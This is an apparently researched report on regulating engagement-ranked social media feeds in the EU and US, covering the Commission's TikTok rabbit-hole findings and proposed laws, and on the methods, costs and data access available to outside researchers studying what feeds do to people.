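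Autopilot resembles the impulsive self in the two-selves model, and the model shows how much a good break could help. In the invented example with a moreishness of 0.8, the user watches an average of four videos after the reflective self has had enough, and gets a benefit of 1 from the session. If a break always returned control to the reflective self within two videos, the overrun would average at most 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44 videos, and the benefit would rise to at least 3.56. The session would shrink only from 14 videos to about 11.4.

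A reminder that people dismiss without thinking would achieve none of this. It could even backfire, as the celebrities' bedtime videos did.

### The finding on "rabbit holes"

In July 2026 the Commission published further preliminary findings against TikTok, on its protection of minors. The third set followed on 6 November and concerned the "For You" feed, which shows TikTok's recommendations. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission calls this a rabbit hole and considers it harmful when the videos concern subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. A Commission spokesperson listed the possible effects as stress, sadness, anxiety, low self-esteem, dissatisfaction with one's body, and worsening of existing conditions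 such as eating disorders.

*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) gives the fullest account of the evidence. Investigators obtained internal documents and data from TikTok, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, including some from trends such as "what I eat in a day". Officials said such videos could look harmless one at a time but do damage through repetition. The investigators did not need the exact algorithm, because they could study what the feed delivered.

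The Commission also examined TikTok's safeguards. TikTok uses what it calls dispersion to avoid recommending a run of similar videos, but investigators found it ineffective. Refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and pressing "not interested" stopped working after a while.

TikTok had already recognised part of the problem in its 2025 risk report, which discusses "Concentrated Content" and accepts that seeing permitted videos repeatedly could affect well-being. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, found that the report gave a single set of ratings to a broad category that also included extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. TikTok rated this category's risk as "Medium-High" before its safeguards and "Medium" after them.

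Isola points out that the evidence for the lower rating included removals of videos that broke the rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion applies to videos that TikTok permits, so the number of removals doesn't show whether someone still gets a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok reported how many people had used the tools that users operate themselves, but not how those tools affected their feeds.

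TikTok may have had better evidence. According to Martin, Bloomberg reported on an internal review showing that TikTok had kept about 10% of its users in a control group that didn't receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after the app had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His case alone can't show whether the changes would have made a difference.

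The case exposes a difficulty in the law. Article 35 requires effective safeguards, and a holdout group is the most reliable way to test whether they work. But a company that uses one knowingly leaves some users without protection it has reason to think they need. A smaller, shorter test that excluded minors would reduce this problem, but the company would learn less about the people most at risk.

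Outsiders can't easily assess the Commission's own evidence, because the Commission has kept its specific testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them. Analyzing videos can show what a feed delivers, but not, by itself, how the videos affect people. The experiments on X found that the feed's ranking had no effect on life satisfaction, although an average across adult volunteers could easily miss serious harm to a small group of vulnerable teenagers. Under the DSA, companies must assess and reduce risks, so the Commission doesn't have to prove that the average user is worse off.

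### What would TikTok have to change?

The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' explicit preferences, stop relying on viewing time when it recommends videos, and make its controls easier to reach (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). It also wants TikTok to test its recommender systems regularly, according to Ströbele Romero. One official told journalists that the investigation was "addressing a business model".

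Giving explicit preferences more weight could have very little effect by itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a video's score is its predicted viewing time in seconds plus a bonus if it matches an interest the user has stated. The predicted viewing time is 40 seconds for a sad video and 20 for a cooking video, and the user has said they like cooking.

| Bonus for a stated interest | Sad video | Cooking video |
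|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 25 |
| 10 | 40 | 30 |
| 30 | 40 | 50 |

Doubling the bonus from 5 to 10 gives the stated interest more weight but doesn't change the order. If the user has never stated an interest, viewing time determines the order however large the bonus is. This is probably the usual case, because so few people use a feed's controls. The Commission's second demand, to stop relying on viewing time, therefore matters much more than its first.

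TikTok would then need another way to rank videos for people who haven't stated any preferences. It could use predicted survey answers, as Facebook does for its short videos. But those predictions are partly based on behaviour, so it isn't clear whether a regulator would accept them as explicit preferences.

Explicit preferences also have limits. Someone with an eating disorder may sincerely ask for more videos about losing weight. A feed that followed that request would still show them one such video after another, so TikTok would need to limit repetition as well.

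TikTok said that the findings were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that it gives users direct and intuitive control over what they see. It can now examine the Commission's evidence and reply. The DSA sets no deadline for a final decision. The Commission could drop the case, fine TikTok, or accept binding commitments from the company, as it did in December 2025 in a separate case about advertising transparency. Commitments seem the most likely outcome. Ströbele Romero reports that the Commission described TikTok as cooperative so far and said it wanted to fix the problem rather than punish the company.

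It is therefore still undecided whether EU law forbids ranking by viewing time, and unclear how far the Commission's reasoning would extend to other platforms. Officials acknowledged that other feeds also create rabbit holes and said they were looking beyond TikTok.

### The EU KIDS Act

The Commission has meanwhile proposed turning some of its demands into law. The EU KIDS Act, which it published on 17 September 2026, drew attention mainly for its proposed minimum age of 15 for opening a social media account, but it would also regulate the feeds of everyone under 18.

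Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, sets out the ranking rules in Article 10. A recommender system for minors would have to:

- give "primary weight" to preferences that the user has explicitly stated
- switch off, by default, recommendations driven by implicit engagement signals from the minor's behaviour
- make no use of personal data collected outside the service
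- avoid suggesting content that puts minors at risk, including through repetition

Companies would also have to evaluate these systems with measures of quality, safety and mental health. Article 9, which covers features around the feed, would bar platforms from designing services in ways likely to encourage compulsive use by minors, for example through autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*).

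Commission officials described the ranking rule more mildly, as a ban on relying *solely* on engagement signals for children, and said their investigation of TikTok had directly inspired it. A company could satisfy such a ban by adding one small survey term to an otherwise unchanged formula. That would not satisfy the rules Rijo describes, under which engagement signals would be off by default.

Even these rules leave gaps. "Primary weight" has no fixed meaning in a weighted sum, because a term's influence depends on more than its weight. If a teenager has chosen "sport" and "comedy", thousands of videos match equally well, so the feed must rank them by something else. A company could also design a prompt that persuades most teenagers to turn on a setting that is off by default.

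Minors might not get better feeds, either. In 2020, for example, Facebook's chronological feed showed people more content from untrustworthy sources. The result would depend on what companies used in place of engagement, and a popularity chart could be worse than some personalised feeds.

The proposal could also affect many adults. Galissaire notes that these duties would apply unless a company had established through an age check that a user was over 18. An adult who declined the check would therefore get the feed designed for minors. This would create a large natural experiment in how adults respond to a feed without engagement signals, although people who refuse age checks are unlikely to be typical.

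In *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* ("The planned EU KIDS Act"), Dreyer, of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, observes that the proposal regulates almost only the design of services, not their content. This helps the EU legally because it can regulate design under its powers over the internal market, whereas judging which content is suitable for children has traditionally been a matter for member states.

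The European Parliament and the member states must approve the KIDS Act before it becomes law. Parliament may want stricter rules. In November 2025 its members called for a minimum age of 16 for social media and a ban on engagement-based recommender algorithms for minors, according to the European Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*.

### The Digital Fairness Act

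The Commission published a second proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. It would update consumer law for nearly all businesses that sell to the public, and it covers adults as well as children. Article 17 would require companies to give people accessible and effective controls for turning off features that can encourage excessive use, such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and rewards for using a service many days in a row.

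That would affect how long a feed goes on and how easily someone can stop, but would not directly change how posts are ranked. A user could switch off infinite scroll and still get a page of posts chosen to maximise replies.

*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), by an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, criticises Article 17 for leaving the work to users. It reports that the Commission considered making companies switch such features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly for fear of disrupting business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal expects a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusing so tiresome that people blamed the law.

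Meta's experience with hiding like counts supports her, since hardly anyone turned that setting on but many people kept it when it was the default. If people treated addictive features the same way, the default would matter far more than whether they could change it.

Her evidence about public opinion is weaker. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents preferred to opt in to addictive features, but that figure counts only people who already supported EU action on the subject. The Commission's point about consumers' experience was also fair, since many people like autoplay for a series of lessons or for music. A default that differed by feature or time of day could partly address both concerns.

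Other parts of the proposal are stricter. They would ban interfaces that manipulate consumers and prohibit a list of specific tricks, including repeatedly asking people to reverse a decision. A company that nagged users to turn infinite scroll back on might break the law. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, and the rules would apply 12 months after the act entered into force. Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on the proposal.

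### American laws on "addictive feeds"

New York and California both passed laws against "addictive feeds" for minors in 2024. Both define an addictive feed, roughly, as one that selects or orders other users' posts based on information about the viewer or the viewer's device. Platforms may not provide one to a minor without a parent's consent. They may still answer searches and show posts from accounts the minor has chosen to follow.

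New York's ban takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalizes the rules she proposed in September 2025. California's statute initially applies to users a platform knows are minors. From 1 January 2027, it extends to anyone the platform has not reasonably determined to be an adult.

Despite their name, these laws restrict personalisation rather than engagement ranking. A platform could still show every 15-year-old in New York the same list of posts, ordered by how many comments each had received across the state, and the angry political post might well come first.

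The laws would also restrict some of the alternatives. A feed that predicts which posts a particular teenager would call worth their time uses information about that teenager, so it needs a parent's consent, as a feed based on viewing time does. Jigsaw's bridging scores would avoid this problem because they depend only on a post's text. The KIDS Act handles this better, since it distinguishes between what minors say they want and what the company infers from their behaviour.

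### Is a ranking speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits how governments can regulate speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws from Florida and Texas that restricted how platforms could remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined the full range of services the laws covered. But the majority wrote that a company makes protected editorial choices when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards, and that a state can't override those choices to achieve what it considers a better balance of opinions.

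In a footnote, the Court's majority left open the question of "feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online". Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that a company might not be expressing anything through such an algorithm, which just gives people what it predicts they will like.

A company that promotes compassion or demotes insults is making the kind of choice that the Court protects, while one that ranks purely by predicted clicks may have a weaker claim to protection. States might therefore be able to restrict ranking by behavioural signals, but courts would probably strike down a law requiring platforms to favour bridging posts, because it would force companies to promote the government's idea of good discussion.

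But hardly any large feed responds *solely* to behaviour. X's published code includes filters for spam and gore, and Facebook demotes clickbait. Courts will have to decide whether a few rules about content protect the whole formula, or whether a state may regulate the behavioural part separately. If a few rules are enough, any company can easily gain protection by adding them.

NetChoice challenged California's law, and in September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of it stand for the time being, blocking only a requirement about hiding like counts. The court held that whether a personalised feed is expressive depends on how that feed works. NetChoice therefore could not settle the question for all its members at once, which left each company to defend its own algorithm.

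### Section 230 and the lawsuits

Another American law, Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act, limits lawsuits after harm has occurred. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Meta. Whether this also protects a platform's decision to *recommend* the post is disputed. The Supreme Court resolved *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023 without deciding the question.

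Appeals courts have since disagreed about whether Section 230 protects recommendations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a dangerous challenge from a video that TikTok had recommended. The court reasoned that if compiling a feed is a company's own expression, as *Moody* suggested, then a claim about the recommendation isn't about someone else's content. Section 230 therefore did not block that claim. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), another appeals court held that Section 230 does protect Facebook's ranking of third-party posts.

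Under the reasoning in *Anderson*, a company that argues in one court that ranking is its own speech makes it harder to argue in another that it is merely passing on other people's speech.

Lawyers for young users have mostly tried to avoid this dispute by suing over product design, such as infinite scroll, notifications and inadequate warnings. In one such case, the Los Angeles trial at which Zuckerberg testified, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 and awarded the plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, $6 million in total. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a child safety case brought by the state's attorney general. Neither jury told Meta what its feed should optimise, because juries award money. The New Mexico case was also largely about sexual exploitation and whether Meta had misled the public about safety.

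A settlement can go further than a jury verdict, because the two sides can agree on changes to the product. Companies have settled some of these cases, including Meta in August 2026 and TikTok in Alabama. Commission officials said that the Alabama settlement "does not go as deep" into TikTok's recommendation system as their own demands do.

### How to comply without changing the feed

Each of these approaches gives a company some way to obey the law while its users go on seeing much the same posts.

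A law that requires a *choice* is the easiest to satisfy in this way. The company builds the alternative feed, leaves the old one as the default and puts the switch in a menu. If 2% of users find the switch, the other 98% see no difference. The company can also make the alternative dull. A list of globally popular videos in languages the user doesn't speak would technically avoid profiling, but most people who tried it would soon switch back. The Amsterdam ruling covers settings that revert to the default, but not unappealing alternatives.

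Banning a signal works only if no permitted signal can replace it. A company that couldn't use viewing time might rank by whether people finish or rewatch videos, which would probably produce a similar order. The KIDS Act would rule out those signals too, because it covers the broader category of implicit engagement signals. The company might then turn behaviour into an explicit preference, for example by asking "More like this?" just after someone has watched three sad videos to the end. A "yes" is an explicit answer, but the company has chosen the moment when the person is most likely to give it on impulse.

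*Liability* after harm leaves the company free to decide how to respond, and it may add warnings, tighten its age checks or settle out of court instead of changing the ranking. A $6 million award equals about twelve minutes of Meta's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. If 2,000 similar claims (a hypothetical but not absurd number) each led to an award of that size, the total would be $12 billion, or almost a fifth of that quarter's revenue. The threat of many such awards could make a company more cautious. But a company can't tell from an award which ranking would have been safe, so its lawyers may advise it to do whatever would look most responsible to a jury.

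A rule is harder to evade if it requires companies to achieve an outcome. Isola argues that Article 35 should work this way for rabbit holes, with safeguards judged by whether they reduce how often, and for how long, people get recommendations that become harmful when repeated. American states would find such a rule difficult to adopt, because they would have to specify which content must not be repeated, and courts are most suspicious of laws that single out speech by its content.

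In Europe, the weak point is how compliance is measured. Suppose a company must not show anyone more than two sad videos in a row. A feed that repeats two sad videos and one cooking video would comply, although two-thirds of its videos are sad. Limiting the total share of sad videos would prevent that, but the company could then define "sad" more narrowly. If its software recognised only half of the sad videos, the company would report a feed that was 40% sad as 20% sad. Companies would find such limits much harder to get around if someone else chose the measure and collected the data.

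## How can outsiders measure what a feed does to people?

Outsiders can collect some of this evidence without a platform's help, in seven main ways. Most of these record what a feed shows or how its users say they feel. Only an experiment can show whether a ranking causes a change in people. Gauthier and colleagues ran such an experiment with X's own two feeds, but outsiders need a browser extension or an open network to test a new ranking.

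| Method | What researchers collect | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading published code | Formulas, weights, filters | What the company says it rewards | The trained models and the pool of posts stay secret |
| Automated test accounts | Posts delivered to a scripted user | How a feed responds to one kind of behaviour | Scripts have no friends, moods or varied interests |
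| Donated data | Files people download from their own accounts | What real users watched, liked or followed | Few people donate, and the files often omit posts they scrolled past |
| Consenting panels | Continuous records of screens or browsing | What different groups see | Can't separate the ranking from users' own choices |
| Repeated surveys | Users' reports of their experiences | Whether those experiences are changing | Can't identify the cause |
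| Reranking extensions | Exposure, behaviour and survey answers | How a new ranking affects the people who get it | Hardly works on phones |
| Custom feeds on open networks | The same, with control of the whole feed | How an entire feed affects people | Few and unusual users |

### Code, test accounts and donated data

The weights that X published in August 2026 show that a predicted reply (5) counts for ten times as much as a predicted like (0.5), but they don't show how many angry posts anyone gets as a result. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), a practical guide to field experiments, explains that a feed's output also depends on closed prediction models and on the "inventory", the full pool of posts that the system could have shown. Published code is therefore most useful for deciding what to test.

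A test account is a program that uses the platform according to a rule, such as watching sad videos to the end and skipping everything else. If researchers run many pairs of accounts that differ only in that rule, they can attribute any consistent difference between the feeds to the rule. The Wall Street Journal ran more than 100 such accounts on TikTok in 2021, and one that lingered on sad videos soon got little else. TikTok objected that real people have more varied interests, which is fair, because the Journal showed that the feed could narrow this way but didn't measure how often it does so for real users. Platforms also try to detect and block automated accounts, and test accounts can't show whether the videos make people feel worse.

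Many platforms let users download a record of their own activity, which they can donate to researchers. A record might show that someone watched 300 videos about dieting in a month. It usually won't show what else the feed offered, so researchers can't tell whether the person sought those videos out. People are also less likely to donate a record that contains something embarrassing.

### Recording what a panel sees

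Panels avoid the gaps in donated files by recording people's activity as it happens. The largest academic example in the United States is the National Internet Observatory at Northeastern University, whose volunteers install software on their browsers and phones. According to its *For Researchers*, about 10,000 people have contributed browsing data since November 2022, and 2,000 to 3,000 are currently active. It lists data on the time people spend on web pages and what Google and Bing show them when they search. The description of an August 2026 workshop, *Studying social experiences online with the National Internet Observatory*, adds data on phone apps, conversations with AI systems, and what participants see and do on social media.

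Having a panel in place saves a lot of time. In one early project, the Observatory's team repeated a study of whether Google gives liberals and conservatives different search results. The repeat took several weeks, compared with three years for the original, and had three times as many participants, according to the Network Science Institute's *The National Internet Observatory welcomes its first external researchers* (2025). Neither study found a partisan difference. The team then compared platforms and found that liberals and conservatives saw similar information on Google and Reddit but very different information on Facebook and X.

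Users of Facebook and X choose whom to follow, so the sites' rankings may not have caused the difference between the two groups. To separate the algorithm's influence from that of users' choices, researchers need to know which posts the algorithm left out, but a recording contains only the posts it selected. Milli and colleagues got around this on Twitter by also fetching each person's chronological feed.

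### Asking users the same questions every few months

A survey can cover people's experiences on every platform without special software. The *Social Media Index* (2023), from the University of Southern California's Neely Center, began with a nationally representative sample of 1,965 American adults. Users of each service answer four questions about the past 28 days, covering negative experiences, content they consider bad for the world, meaningful connections and useful learning. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge later borrowed these questions.

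The Neely Center ran six rounds of its user survey between March 2023 and January 2025. In the last one, 33% of X's users and 25% of Facebook's said they had seen content they considered bad for the world, the highest rates among 16 services (Motyl, *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years*). About 51% of YouTube's users said they had learned something useful or important. The questions are the same for every service and no platform controls them, so a company can't improve its result by redefining "harmful".

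The index is much less precise for small platforms. About 15.5% of American adults use Reddit, which would be roughly 305 people in a sample of 1,965. A percentage based on 305 people has a margin of error of up to 5.6 points. Only 1.4% use Bluesky, which would be about 28 people in the same sample, and the maximum margin rises to nearly 19 points.

People who leave a platform drop out of the survey's results for it. X lost more than a quarter of its American monthly users over the two years. If the unhappiest users left, the average experience of those remaining would improve even if the feed hadn't changed. Because the survey covers the same people each time, researchers could check this by looking at the earlier answers of those who left.

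The index also records only whether something happened, not how often. Someone who used to see ten hateful posts a day and now sees one would answer "yes" both times. The index is best for spotting large differences that need explaining, and Motyl accepts that it can't isolate their causes. For example, X's users became more likely to report learning something in the round that covered the 2024 election, which may have had more to do with the election than with X.

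### Inside a reranking extension

To test causes, researchers can change the feed on its way to the user's screen. The method that Piccardi and colleagues describe, and that the Prosocial Ranking Challenge extended to three platforms, has seven steps:

1. A participant opens the site, and the extension catches the platform's reply before the page displays it.
2. The extension sends a batch of posts to the researchers' server, typically 30 to 50.
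3. Software on the server scores each post, for example for compassion or hostility.
4. The server reorders the posts, and may also remove some or add others.
5. The server returns the new list, and the page displays it as if it had come from the platform.
6. The extension logs which posts appear on the screen, how long the site stays open, and what the participant likes, shares or writes.
7. The researchers survey participants before, during and after the experiment.

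X sends about 35 posts in each batch. Facebook sends only five, so the challenge's extension fetched ten posts there before showing anything and another 35 in the background. The extension did not move advertisements, or photos and videos without text.

Researchers can easily move posts down a feed, but moving good ones up is harder because the batch contains only posts the platform has already picked. If the platform chose all 50 for engagement, even the gentlest may be fairly provocative. Researchers can add other posts by writing them, collecting them from a list of public accounts or copying them from another participant's feed. Invented posts need working like and share buttons, or participants will notice that something is wrong.

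Researchers need to log which posts people see because people don't always see the whole batch. Moving a post from 10th place to 40th doesn't affect whether someone sees it if they read only five posts or all 50. Over six months, Stray and colleagues recorded 196 million items that participants saw, 84 million actions such as likes and shares, and 1.2 million posts and comments that participants wrote.

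Surveys inside the feed can record moods that pass before a final questionnaire, but they get few answers. The challenge put one question a week into participants' feeds and received between 1,614 and 2,721 answers for each of the five measures it reported, too few to detect anything but a large effect.

### Delays, breakdowns and phones

Every batch of posts has to travel to the server and back, which slows the first screen. Later batches load in the background while people read, so there is usually only one wait per visit. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X, the round trip added about three seconds. Only 24 of the 1,256 participants mentioned the delay afterwards, although anyone who found it unbearable may have quit before being asked.

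In the challenge, the total delay was one or two seconds. The server held every reply for half a second so all the groups waited equally long. The team increased the delay gradually during each person's first two weeks, before changing any posts, so that a sudden slowdown wouldn't make people uninstall the extension.

Platforms can redesign their pages without warning, which may stop the extension from working. Piccardi and colleagues have found the relevant parts fairly stable, but recommend monitoring the extension throughout a long experiment. Researchers' own software breaks too. For about its first two weeks, Diverse Approval changed feeds at x.com but not at twitter.com, the site's old address. A fault in recording Facebook views made one of the challenge's preregistered engagement measures unusable. In January, the software that labelled new posts for Challenging Stereotypes failed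 for just over two weeks, so participants got stale posts while many were answering the final survey.

The platform's algorithm may also respond to the experiment. If an extension pushes hostile posts down, the participant clicks on fewer of them, and the platform may learn to recommend fewer. The researchers then measure the combined effect of their ranking and the platform's response to it.

Phones are the biggest gap, because their apps encrypt traffic in a way that blocks interception and app stores don't allow altered copies of Facebook or TikTok. Researchers could build their own app that opens the platform's mobile website and reuses much of the extension's code. Android users can install such an app from outside the official store, but Apple might reject it, and participants would have to give up the app they normally use. For now, Piccardi and colleagues suggest asking participants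 to use the platform only on their computers, or estimating their phone use by comparing the likes the extension recorded with all the likes on their account.

### Other people's posts

A participant can agree to share their own clicks, but their feed also contains posts by people who haven't agreed to take part in the study. This is a modest concern on X, where most posts are public. On Facebook, the browser extension may capture a cousin's message about an illness that was meant for 40 friends.

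The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tried to limit where such posts could go. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* barred contestants' final software from sending posts to outside services or collecting data about a participant's social network. The software had to run on the team's own machines, with a language model small enough to score about 300 posts in half a second. The two winning entries that used OpenAI's models ran them on posts collected in advance from selected sources, and used smaller models to sort the posts in participants' feeds.

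Scoring posts on the participant's own computer would protect third parties better, but would rule out large models. Researchers could also keep the scores and delete the text, but then they couldn't check a classifier's mistakes or rescore the posts with a better one. Copying posts between participants needs particular care because it could show a private post to strangers.

### Building the whole feed

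Bluesky avoids several of these problems because its users can subscribe to a feed run by researchers, on a phone as well as a computer. For the experiment in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, the researchers classified roughly 20 million public posts and used three feeds of their own, so a post could reach the top even if an engagement ranking would never have selected it.

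The disadvantage is that the researchers aren't studying Facebook, TikTok or X, and the 1.4% of American adults who use Bluesky may react differently from everyone else.

### How many people does an experiment need?

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result, at the 5% level, if the effect is real. For two groups of equal size:

people per group ≈ 15.7 / effect²

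The effect is measured in standard deviations. With n people in each group, chance alone typically shifts the difference between the group averages by √(2/n) standard deviations, the standard error. A result is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or 2.8 in total. Setting the effect equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives the formula.

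| Effect (standard deviations) | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 393 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 |
| 0.03 | 17,400 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people, which is why the small effects found so far are so expensive to study.

A baseline survey can reduce these sample sizes. Most of the variation in how people feel about the parties existed before the experiment, and subtracting each person's first answer from their last removes much of it. If the two answers have a correlation of r, the number of people needed is multiplied by 2 × (1 − r). A correlation of 0.75 halves it, so detecting an effect of 0.03 takes 8,700 people per group. Subtraction only helps if the correlation is above 0.5, and below that it increases the number needed.

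The challenge seems to have needed about half as many participants as comparing only their final answers would have required for the same precision. The gap between participants' ratings of the two parties had a standard deviation of 35 degrees, and about 5,000 people answered a follow-up survey. Comparing only their final answers would have given a standard error of about 1.1 degrees, while the actual standard error was 0.79 degrees.

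Pooling several rankings also reduces the number of people needed per ranking. The challenge assigned two-sevenths of its participants to the control group and one-seventh to each of five rankings. With that split, comparing all five rankings together against the control group takes about 5.5 / effect² people per ranking. An effect of 0.03 therefore requires about 6,100 people per ranking, or about 3,000 if a baseline measurement halves the number needed.

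But the pooled result is an average. If one ranking has an effect of 0.1 and the other four have none, the average effect is 0.02, and detecting it would take nearly 14,000 people per ranking without a baseline. Testing the effective ranking separately would take only about 1,200. Pooling therefore makes sense when researchers expect all the rankings to work about equally well.

### What the people cost

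When the contest opened in January 2024, Stray and colleagues estimated that recruiting and paying participants would cost about $50,000 per ranking, or about $33 for each of the roughly 1,500 people planned for each group. By the formula, a group that size should be large enough to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. At the same price per person, a group large enough to detect an effect of 0.03 would cost $580,000, or about half that with a good baseline measurement.

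Recruitment cost over $400,000, or about $43 for each of the 9,386 people in the final sample and $107 for each of the 3,739 who answered the last survey. More than 80% of the money went on finding people rather than paying them for surveys. Many people didn't understand when they would be paid, which may be why so many uninstalled the extension immediately. The team thinks clearer instructions and monthly emails would have kept more of them.

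Even with more money, the team couldn't have recruited enough people quickly. Only 3.7% of the people screened ended up in the sample, and the team says it "essentially saturated the consumer market research industry for a few weeks". At that rate, finding two groups of 17,400 would require screening about 940,000 people.

### Sharing the work

In *The Real Costs of Collaborative CSS*, an interview about computational social science, Budak (2026) discusses several costs besides recruitment: constructing outcome measures, relying on toxicity scores, engineering the content filters and coordinating many institutions. Budak helped design the challenge and gave a lecture on the same problems at Duke University in April 2026. Most of these costs recur whenever a new team starts from nothing, so shared infrastructure could save a lot of money.

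Maintained software would be the first priority, because an extension that worked last year may not work now. Piccardi and colleagues have released their extension, FeedMonitor, for others to adapt. Content filters also need upkeep. Stray and colleagues had to drop classifiers for profanity and flirtation because they flagged too many constructive posts, and other teams shouldn't have to rediscover this problem.

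Results would be easier to compare if studies used the same outcome measures. Participants in the challenge answered the Neely Center's questions about a two-week period instead of 28 days, so their answers can't be compared directly with those in the index.

The way researchers calculate a score can also change the size of the effect they report. In the challenge, the gap in warmth toward the two parties shrank by 0.042 standard deviations, and the gap in comfort with having friends from each party by 0.034. Yet the index combining them fell by only 0.027. An average of two measures, properly rescaled, shouldn't show a smaller effect than either of them. The team probably didn't rescale it, in which case the true fall in polarization was about 0.04 standard deviations. Repeating the experiment would then take less than half as many people as the published figure implies.

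A shared ethics board could develop consistent rules for handling third parties' posts, instead of leaving each university to write its own. The Observatory already has part of such a system, which requires outside academics to complete ethics training, have their institution sign a data agreement and analyse the data on Northeastern's secure computers.

Several pieces of this infrastructure exist in 2026, with different funders:

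| Resource | What it offers | Who has paid |
|---|---|---|
| National Internet Observatory | Data from a standing panel | US National Science Foundation |
| Neely Social Media Index | Repeated survey of experiences | University of Southern California, Knight Foundation |
| FeedMonitor | Open code for reranking experiments | US and Swiss national science foundations, Stanford University |
| Prosocial Ranking Challenge | A tested design for three platforms | Foundations, individual donors, Google's Jigsaw |

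Little of this money is permanent. In January 2026 the Neely Center (2026) announced a five-year, $4 million initiative, but the money also has to cover work on AI, a youth advisory panel and fellowships. Government grants can end when political priorities change. People may doubt a study of feeds if Google helped fund it, because Google owns YouTube.

Researchers lack a large standing panel whose feeds they can alter. The Observatory offers data for analysis, not experiments. Even if it could rerank feeds, an experiment that split its 2,500 active members into two groups could detect only effects of about 0.08 standard deviations or larger, assuming that a baseline measurement halves the number of participants needed. With 20,000 members, it could detect effects as small as about 0.03. Paying each member $60 a year (an invented figure) would cost $1.2 million annually, before software and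 staff. That is three times what the challenge spent on recruitment, but the same people could take part in several experiments. They would need breaks between experiments, because accounts that someone starts following during one can keep shaping their feed after it ends.

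## What data can independent researchers get, and does access work?

Even a much larger panel couldn't show which posts a feed left out or what a company learned from its own tests, because only the platforms have those records. Since 2023, companies have closed the main free tools for collecting public posts. The EU has given researchers a legal right to request non-public data, but by mid-September 2026, more than ten months after the detailed rules took effect, regulators had not approved any requests.

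### What closed, and what replaced it

Until 2023, academics could download up to 10 million tweets a month for free through Twitter's research API (a connection that lets one program request data from another). Twitter ended free access that year, and its packages for heavy users reportedly started at $42,000 a month. Meta closed CrowdTangle in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Researchers and journalists had used CrowdTangle to see which public posts on Facebook and Instagram drew the most reactions.

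Meta's replacement, the Content Library, is better in one respect, because it includes view counts. But researchers have to apply for access and do most of their analysis in a secure environment, and journalists at commercial news outlets can't use it.

TikTok opened a research API in 2023. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) calls it "mysteriously incomplete and buggy". In 2025, researchers at the non-profit AI Forensics checked the API against videos from donated user data and found that it had no information on one in eight of them. The missing videos included advertisements and videos from particular accounts, so a study of either could go badly wrong, whereas a random loss of the same size would hardly matter.

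Researchers could learn little about ranking even from a complete record of public posts. Suppose 200 sad videos have 10,000 views each. The feed might have shown one video to each of two million people, or all 200 to the same 10,000 people. The European Commission calls the second case a rabbit hole, but the view counts are the same in both. Researchers need exposure logs, which record what the feed showed each user.

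### Two routes in the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the DSA creates two ways to get data from the largest platforms, both for research on systemic risks in the EU. Under Article 40(12), researchers ask the platform directly for data that is already public. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and take only what they need, according to the European Commission (2025). They don't have to work at a university. People at non-profit organisations also qualify, according to *Researchers’ access to data*, a guide from the Romanian regulator ANCOM.

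Article 40(4) covers non-public data and is only for vetted researchers, who must belong to a research organisation but don't have to be in the EU. It depended on a delegated act, which is a set of detailed rules the Commission adopts under powers in the main law. The act took effect on 29 October 2025, according to *Delegated Act on Data Access for Researchers Enters into Force*, a notice from the Polish regulator UKE.

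The preamble to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of data that vetted researchers can request, including much of what a study of feeds would need.

| Data | Public route, Article 40(12) | Vetted route, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Public posts and reaction counts | Yes | Only with a good reason for not using other sources |
| Records of what individual users saw | No | Yes, among the examples |
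| Data used to personalise recommendations | No | Yes, among the examples |
| Results of A/B tests the company has run | No | Yes, among the examples |
| Weights in the ranking formula | No, unless the company has published them | Arguably; the examples include "data related to content recommendations" |
| A new experiment | No | No |

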